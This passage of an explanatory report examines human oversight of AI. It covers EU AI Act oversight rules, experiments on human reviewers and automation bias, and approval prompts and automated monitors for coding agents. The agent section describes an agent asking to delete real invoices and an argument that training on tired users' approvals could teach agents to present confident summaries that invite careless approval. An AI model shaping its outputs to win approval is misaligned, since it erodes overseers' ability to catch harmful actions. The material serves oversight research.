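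4. The person whom the bank puts in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, so far as is appropriate and proportionate.
5. Two people must confirm every match made by a system for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

The five abilities in the fourth paragraph would mean something like this for the loan officer:

- **Understanding and monitoring.** She knows that the program does badly on people with irregular incomes, and can see when refusals suddenly rise.
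- **Awareness of automation bias.** She knows that people tend to rely too much on a recommendation.
- **Interpretation.** She can tell whether a score of 70 means a 70 per cent chance of repayment or a place in a ranking.
- **Override.** She can set the program aside for a particular applicant, or disregard or reverse its output.
- **Stopping.** She can halt it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. For a bank, that presumably means applications waiting in a queue, not a program that refuses everyone until somebody restarts it.

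The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required the person overseeing a high-risk AI system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. The final text requires that person to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", which is easier to achieve when even the system's developers can't entirely explain how it works.

The fourth paragraph of Article 14 concerns what the person overseeing a system is able to do, and it doesn't require her to examine every application. A bank, for example, could let its program send out refusals by itself while she watches the overall figures and reverses any decision that looks wrong. That might satisfy Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still prohibit the refusals. A 2021 Commission review was stricter about policing, migration and asylum, where it called for a human always to make the final decision. Under the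 2019 definitions, most of Article 14 requires a human on the loop or in command, and only its fifth paragraph requires one in the loop.

Article 14 doesn't define "effectively". Oversight might count as effective whenever the loan officer has the information and a stop button, which an inspector can check quickly, or only when fewer applicants are wrongly refused, which requires counting the wrongful refusals. Its second paragraph favours the stricter reading because it gives the purpose of oversight as reducing risk, but it says only that oversight "shall aim" to do so.

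### Who has to deal with automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They couldn't find out from the legislative history why it names only automation bias. A loan officer may also distrust a program that is right, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. An applicant who loses a loan for that reason is no better off than one whose refusal by the program the officer accepted without checking.

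They object mainly to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable the loan officer to remain aware of automation bias, yet the bias occurs at the bank. It may depend on how many files she must clear in an hour, or whether her manager asks her to justify disagreeing with the system. The provider can put a warning on the screen but can't reduce her workload. Article 26 requires the bank to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias.

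The provider can specify oversight measures for the bank to carry out, perhaps including a limit on files per hour, and Article 26 of the Act requires deployers such as the bank to follow the instructions for use. But the same article leaves the bank free to organise its own resources when it carries out those measures, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a limit on workload.

Enforcement is even harder, because to prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would have to show that the officer accepted an output she should have rejected. For many decisions, including most loan refusals, nobody knows the right answer. Checking whether the training slides mention automation bias is much easier, so a company may satisfy the regulator with a slide that changes nobody's behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards should refer to the latest research on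 how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for the result. They also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

### Two people for each biometric match

Remote biometric identification compares a person's face or other features, captured at a distance, with many records in a database. The European Commission distinguishes this from the check at an automated passport gate, which compares a traveller with one record. A deployer can't act on a remote identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

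Suppose a system at a stadium wrongly matches 100 visitors to a list of banned fans, and a checker mistakenly confirms one wrong match in ten. With one checker, ten innocent visitors are turned away. With two whose mistakes are independent, the expected number is

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

However, the checkers' mistakes may not be independent. If they are wrong mainly when two people look alike, they will tend to confirm the same wrong matches, and the number could stay close to ten. The word "separately", which wasn't in the 2021 proposal, should at least stop the second checker from just agreeing with the first. Two checkers will also miss more correct matches than one. If each recognises 95 per cent of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they confirm only about 90 per cent.

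The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match can have especially serious consequences in these fields, and the police are among the most likely users of such systems.

### Labelling and accuracy in Articles 10 and 15

The Act deals with the radiologist's work in Article 10, which covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. Providers must manage the preparation of this data properly, including its annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. A company training a program on chest scans would have to consider whether the scans resemble those of the hospitals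 that will use the program, and whether the labels are right.

Article 10 sets requirements for the data but doesn't require a person to supply the labels. The company could replace the radiologist with another program if its labels were good enough. The overseer in Article 14, however, must be a "natural person", the legal term for a human being. The training sense and the decision sense therefore have different legal consequences, although the Act uses neither name. The White Paper had already listed training data, accuracy and human oversight as separate requirements.

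Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. It also requires the provider of a system that keeps learning after its release to eliminate or reduce the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the data that the system later takes in.

The loan officer's decisions can create such a loop. Suppose the program recommends 100 refusals, of which 20 are wrong, and she corrects only five. If the bank then uses her decisions as labels, the program receives 15 wrongful refusals marked as correct and may learn to repeat them, so automation bias could harm later applicants as well as those 15. Her decisions are acts of oversight under Article 14, but once the provider trains on them, their quality also falls under Articles 10 and 15.

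Like the tests for meaningful involvement in a loan decision, the three articles don't require anyone to measure how accurate the officer and the program are together.

### Dates, standards and guidance

None of these requirements binds providers or deployers yet. The rules for the listed high-risk uses, including credit and employment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. The program that reads chest scans would normally fall under the later date and the bank's program under the earlier one.

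The Digital Omnibus on AI is separate from the pending package that would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says its formal purpose is to simplify the implementation of the AI rules. The official consolidated text marks no changes to Article 14. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law does widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which affects training data. A bank can't easily test whether its program treats ethnic groups differently if the law stops it from using data on ethnicity.

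The details are meant to come from harmonised standards, technical specifications that a provider can follow to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies were still writing them when Laux and Ruschemeier published their article in 2025. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that standards will settle every question of value that the Act leaves open. A standard could specify how a screen should display uncertainty, for example, but it is less suited to deciding how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

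The Commission has also drafted guidance on which systems count as high-risk. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a provider of a general-purpose system, including a platform for AI agents, can avoid the stricter duties only if it consistently excludes high-risk uses in its technical documents, marketing and contracts. A company that sells an agent for office work and advertises that it can also screen job applicants would have to meet Article 14 in full.

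## Experiments on whether a human reviewer improves accuracy

In experiments, human reviewers have often made a good system worse, so the bank's program may not make fewer mistakes when the loan officer reviews its decisions. A labeller's answers can make a model more accurate, and a few wrong ones may do little harm because the model learns from thousands of labels at once. Each of a reviewer's mistakes, by contrast, affects one applicant.

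### Corrections and new mistakes

Suppose a program makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision. She overturns a share c of the wrong ones, which corrects them, and a share f of the right ones, which spoils them. The errors that remain are the wrong decisions she let through and the right ones she spoiled:

new error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

With c at 50 per cent and f at 5 per cent, the results are:

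| Program's error rate | Errors she misses | Right answers she spoils | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 7.25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4.95% | 5.45% |

She is equally skilled in every row, and always ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But when the program errs 5 per cent of the time, there are 19 right decisions for her to spoil for every wrong one she could correct. Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, which means

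e > f / (c + f)

This reviewer improves accuracy only if the program's error rate is above 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1 per cent. Above that rate, more than half of her changes are right. When the program's error rate is 5 per cent, only about a third of them are.

Both c and f will change as the program improves. The obvious mistakes will probably disappear first, leaving ones that are harder to spot, which lowers c. A reviewer who learns that the program is usually right may also overturn fewer decisions, which lowers f. The formula counts all errors equally, but a bank that thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than a bad loan might accept more errors in total to have fewer wrongful refusals. The formula also works only for yes-or-no decisions, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

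### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers c. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it. London police officers using live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

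The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises f. A reviewer may discount good advice because she has seen the system make a mistake or because she trusts her own judgement more. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number detained. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

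A reviewer who accepts everything has a c and an f of zero, so she leaves the program's error rate unchanged. Automation bias therefore makes her useless as a check, but it can't by itself make the decisions worse than the program's own, because she would have to change right answers to wrong ones. Automation bias does harm when the person would have decided better without the program.

The same reviewer can accept bad recommendations and overturn good ones, because she can't tell them apart. If she overturns one decision in ten at random, she corrects 10 per cent of the program's errors (c) and reverses 10 per cent of its correct decisions (f). If the program was wrong 5 per cent of the time, the final decisions are wrong 14 per cent of the time. Warning her about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, may just make her overturn more recommendations of both kinds.

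### Sele and Chugunova's experiment

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can adjust a recommendation instead of having to accept it. In autumn 2021 they recruited 292 participants in Zurich, about half of them students at the technical university ETH. Participants saw nine facts about each of several American high-school students, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject, and predicted the student's percentile in a national maths test.

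Each participant judged 20 students in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova selected recommendations that differed by at most 2 percentiles between the two sources for the same student, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Participants earned more if their predictions were accurate.

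For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction. The other 184, the humans in the loop, saw the recommendation already filled in and could submit or change it. In this group, Sele and Chugunova gave people the source they hadn't chosen 40 per cent of the time, to test whether choosing a source made people better at using it. They found no good evidence that it did.

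People chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept its recommendation, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. Being able to change it also made them more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, against 41). But the predictions were less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4 (p = 0.04).

The people in the loop changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping them, but they changed the worst ones less often and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants changed 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles on average and the smaller ones by 11.3.

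A likely reason is that participants could not tell from the profile when the model had made a large error. If a student with an ordinary profile came near the top in maths, the same nine facts would mislead both the model and the person checking it. The participants had no other information, and they never learned how accurate their earlier predictions had been.

Participants changed the model's recommendations as often as the human ones, but by less. (In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, the researchers write that participants changed the model's less often, which doesn't match the paper.) Sele and Chugunova count the smaller changes as automation bias. Participants did treat nearly identical advice differently depending on its source, but the average participant would have done better to change nothing, so it is odd to fault them for changing too little.

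The loss of accuracy was small, about 3 per cent of the average error. The participants weren't admissions officers, and they couldn't telephone applicants, as a loan officer might. The experiment is better evidence that human review can miss the worst mistakes than that it usually reduces accuracy. Participants still wanted a human involved. When asked how often a human should stay in the loop for important decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they answered 75 on average, and more than 30 per cent chose 100.

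### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

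To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by how much results vary between participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive figure means people and AI together did better than the baseline.

| Baseline and type of experiment | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
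| The better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually made better decisions with the AI's help, but adding a person didn't usually improve on the AI's results alone. A company selling decision software could truthfully cite the first row, while a critic could cite the second. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that the negative result was "our most surprising finding", since many people would have expected the combination to perform best.

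Two tasks from a single study illustrate the last two rows. Both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and people with the AI 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. If the participants caught half of the AI's mistakes about hotel reviews, they must also have changed about 24 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

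Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain how a person and an AI together can outperform either alone, which averaging their abilities could not do. The explanation is a hypothesis because the researchers compared experiments and didn't test how participants decided whether to trust the AI or themselves.

Results varied widely around these averages, and about 98 per cent of the variation in the second row came from real differences between experiments rather than chance differences in who took part. The experiments may also not resemble ordinary work. The first row may be too favourable, because the researchers found signs that journals preferred studies in which AI helped people. That preference is less likely to have distorted the negative result. However, the negative result comes from AI systems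 that are now several years old. AI has improved much faster than people have, so more tasks probably belong in the last row today.

### Green's survey of government policies

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, compared research of this kind with what governments were requiring. He collected 41 policy documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that predict risks in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them into three groups:

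- Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stressed that a person must keep discretion. Canada, for example, required a person to make the final decision in federal cases with a high impact.
- Seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of the three approaches has good evidence behind it. An agency can satisfy the first with a token reviewer. The second relies on people to override recommendations when they should, which they usually fail to do. The third adds that reviewers should understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations have sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to check.

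Green's second argument is that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to look at a score that isn't allowed to change any. Since the court didn't trust the program, it should have examined it. He adds that oversight also shifts blame from the officials who chose a system to the employee who uses it.

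This argument is strongest when a government would not have allowed the system without a reviewer, because the reason for allowing it disappears if the reviewer can't do the job. It is weaker against the AI Act, which also sets requirements for data and accuracy. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their program's errors. He also reads the EU regulators' 2018 guidelines as requiring reviewers to disagree with the system routinely, but the guidelines set no quota for disagreement.

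### Institutional oversight

Green wants to replace the reviewer as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report. It must consider whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, as many critics say of facial recognition by the police. If not, the division of work depends on two things:

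| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm isn't trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

An algorithm counts as trustworthy if the agency has tested it openly and found it accurate and fair enough for what is at stake. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they make decisions with it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if decisions improve, and must then keep monitoring reviewers, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

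In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

The proposal would require a measurement that existing laws do not. An agency could estimate c and f by giving reviewers old cases with known answers among the new ones, as labelling companies do with test questions. This is harder for a bank, because it does not know the right answers for the people it refused.

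In three of the four situations, Green would keep decisions with people unless research shows that the algorithm helps. This default is open to challenge. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did considerably better on average than people without it, so waiting for local tests could leave applicants with worse decisions in the meantime. A council's approval also would not make a popular but inaccurate program more accurate.

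### Better screens, first judgements and selective review

The poor results might reflect bad design more than a limit on what reviewers can do, and Green accepts that some improvement is likely. But the most popular ideas, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together in the 106 experiments.

Asking the reviewer for her own answer before she sees the program's is more promising. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had participants judge defendants in a simulated public-sector system and varied whether the AI's advice came before or after their own judgement. Wrong advice affected participants' judgements, particularly when they saw it before making their own. A prior judgement also shows what the reviewer would have thought without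 the program, though it doesn't add to her knowledge.

When a program and its human reviewer disagree, someone has to decide between them. Suppose the program is right about 95 per cent of yes-or-no loan decisions and a loan officer about 85 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 18.5 per cent of cases, and the program is right in 77 per cent of those. If the officer's decision always stands, the error rate is 15 per cent. If a senior colleague settles the disagreements and is right in 90 per cent of them, the error rate falls to 2.6 per cent. If the colleague is right in only 70 per cent, it is 6.3 per cent, which is worse than the program's error rate of 5 per cent when it works alone.

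The gain comes from the program and the officer making different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports the same effect in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that combined several people with several AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone. The people in these groups made their own diagnoses rather than approving or rejecting the AI's.

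Another remedy is to review only the decisions to which the program assigns the lowest confidence, as CrowdFlower's product did. Suppose the program that is wrong 5 per cent of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 40 of them are among the 200 decisions with the lowest confidence. If the reviewer with a c of 50 per cent and an f of 5 per cent checked everything, the total would rise to about 73 errors. If she checks only the 200, she corrects 20 errors and makes 8, so the total falls to 38. The other ten errors go unreviewed, but checking the remaining 800 decisions would correct only five of them and add about 40 new errors.

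There is little experimental evidence on this. The closest in the meta-analysis comes from three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result could easily be due to chance. A reviewer who sees only hard cases may also get worse at judging ordinary ones.

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of working in the loop, which have very different effects on performance and skill development. "Self-automators", who leave the work to the AI, are unlikely to develop the skills they would need to check it.

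A reviewer may also be worth having for reasons unrelated to these error rates. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine possible roles for the person, and correcting the system is only one of them.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

All of these remedies become harder to apply once the system is much better than the people reviewing it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* that October, of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. The system and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

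On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. Physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet were right 36 per cent of the time, and those who couldn't were right 22 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

Suppose a physician from the 36 per cent group diagnosed 100 of the hard cases independently of the system. The system would get 17 wrong, and she would get about six of those right. She would also get about 53 of the system's 83 correct cases wrong. If she used her own diagnosis whenever they disagreed, she would lose about 53 correct diagnoses and gain about six. Even six is probably too many, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too.

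A sensible physician wouldn't insist on their own diagnosis every time, and recognising a good diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. Microsoft compared the system with physicians working separately, so the study doesn't show how well they would review its diagnoses. The hotel review experiment suggests that they would make those diagnoses less accurate on average. Beginners using the bird program had a similar difficulty, because they often couldn't recognise the right sparrow when they saw it.

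The comparison may also make the system look better than it is. The technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). The simulation didn't establish whether patients would be better off (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

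Another study in *Science* found that o1, an older OpenAI model, consistently outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases (summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks*, 2026). In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study in which experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with about 60 per cent accuracy and an AI system did better. The article argues that the main problem used to be faulty systems and is now how people interact with good ones.

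Physicians may still be better than language models at some parts of diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A physician might therefore help more by considering other possible conditions early on than by approving the final diagnosis.

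The reviewer can also check the system's inputs. If a patient forgot to mention a medicine, or a test result belongs to somebody else, she may notice an error that the system can't detect. She can then correct the record and run the system again, which puts few of its correct answers at risk. Similarly, the German bank adviser who knew about his customer's severance payment didn't have to be better than the program at predicting who repays, because he had information that the program lacked.

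## AI agents that ask for approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before they act. The user who answers is a human in the loop in the decision sense, because the action goes ahead only if she approves it. If the developer also uses her answers to improve the agent, she is in the loop in the training sense too.

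### One task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why an online shop prints the wrong date on its invoices, and to fix it. Under the product's original default settings, every command and every change to a file needed approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The work might go like this:

1. The agent reads several files. It doesn't ask first, because reading changes nothing.
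2. It finds that the shop uses the server's time zone instead of the customer's, and asks to change three lines in one file. She approves.
3. It asks to run the shop's tests. She approves.
4. One test fails, so it asks to change a second file. She approves.
5. It asks to delete a folder that looks like leftover test data. She recognises real invoices and refuses.
6. The agent leaves the folder alone and finishes. She reads the changed code before it goes live.

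Her refusal at step 5 saves the invoices. Reading the finished code wouldn't have saved them, because deleting a folder leaves no trace in the code.

A refusal is also a label, since it marks an action that a user didn't want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing an automated check on 52 risky actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an automated reviewer on actions that employees had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of them.

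Both companies used these clicks to test a check, not to train an agent. A research system called Hedwig comes closer to training. It learns from programmers' decisions when to ask them for input, according to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

### The argument of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent inherits roles from aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The programmer with the invoices, for example, must prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with autonomous weapons. The programmer's responses can also train the model, as in machine learning.

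They give this history in one sentence, citing earlier work for each line, and don't trace who borrowed the phrase from whom. Their history fits the record better than the common account that the phrase passed from machine learning into law, but it leaves out European data-protection law.

Their main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge's operators, the programmer loses practice at the work she has to judge, and her attention fades as she reviews a stream of requests that are nearly all harmless.

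Mitchell and colleagues then add a step that Bainbridge's process plants didn't have, in which people's approvals are used to train the agent. Suppose an agent presents some plans with every doubtful step listed and others as short, confident summaries. A rested programmer reads both kinds and refuses the bad plans, but a tired one approves the summaries and sends the longer plans back with questions. If the developer counts approval as success, training will favour confident summaries, and the next tired programmer will have less to check. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever approval stops being a good sign that the action was right, which is a risk in any training that relies on human feedback.

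The paper reports no new experiment, and its claims have quite different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| People who monitor automation accept wrong outputs and lose attention | Decades of research by others |
| Extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | Early studies of AI use in several fields, and users' own reports |
| Careless approvals teach agents to invite careless approval | An argument from how developers train and evaluate models |
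| Pauses, breaks, rotation and planted errors would help | Mostly research in other settings; two of the proposed measures are new |

The second claim is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who supervised an agent for months. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but it doesn't show that they became worse at judging essays. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential".

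### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. An earlier Anthropic post reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users refuse more often when the decision is bigger, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

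Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

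Programmers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. Testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner, in which case fatigue doesn't explain the whole drop. Anthropic published the result to justify making its automated check the default.

If real users behave like the testers, their approval is nearly useless as a label for whether an action is safe. Suppose one requested action in 100 is dangerous, and a user refuses 13.6 per cent of the dangerous actions and 3 per cent of the safe ones. About 0.9 per cent of the actions she approves are dangerous, barely less than the 1 per cent among all requests. Of the actions she refuses, only about 4 per cent are dangerous.

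A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. In February, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

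Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. In the terms of the weapons debate, these users have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The figures fit Anthropic's interpretation, but they don't show that people interrupt at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction.

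### What programmers report

Survey evidence suggests that developers who carefully review the code their AI agents write may still approve the agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

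Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Without that adjustment, the gap might have arisen because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The finding still doesn't show that knowing about such problems makes developers careless.

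Of the developers, 83 per cent said that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and half admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of strain, though a one-time survey can't show whether anyone's skills have declined.

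Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully. A third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default, but 76.6 per cent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee thought that checking each request defeated the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

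Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system that learns from past approvals could grant permissions the user never really chose, because a run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference.

Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for an alert user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. People don't report problems at random, so these numbers don't show how common either problem is.

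### Three months of reviewing a learning assistant

All of this evidence concerns approval before an action. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people who reviewed an AI system's work afterwards. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week for three months. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

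The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for discussing interesting ones with each other. For another of the changes, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions so that it would explain context more briefly and give less away in its hints.

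The tutors were therefore both reviewing the assistant and helping to shape it, like the programmer whose clicks become labels. But they doubted that their work mattered, because the assistant changed only once. They also contradicted one another, and one tutor noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this inconsistency, because somebody first has to decide how the assistant should behave.

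The study, with eight tutors over three weeks, was too small and too short to show that any particular feature works. It examined how the tutors experienced the job and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

### Fewer prompts, firmer limits and time to think

Approving every step is impractical on a long task. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and the programmer spends ten seconds on each, the review takes more than five and a half hours. Anthropic concluded in February that good oversight "doesn't require approving every action", as long as people can intervene when it matters.

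One remedy is to ask people only about higher-impact or uncertain actions, which Microsoft has argued for, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, asking her about more actions beyond a certain point makes the outcome less safe, because harmless requests use up the attention she needs for dangerous ones. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts fit the pattern.

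AI companies increasingly use a second AI system to pick out the consequential actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. The agent then found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and asked the user about the other three. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats under its automated review.

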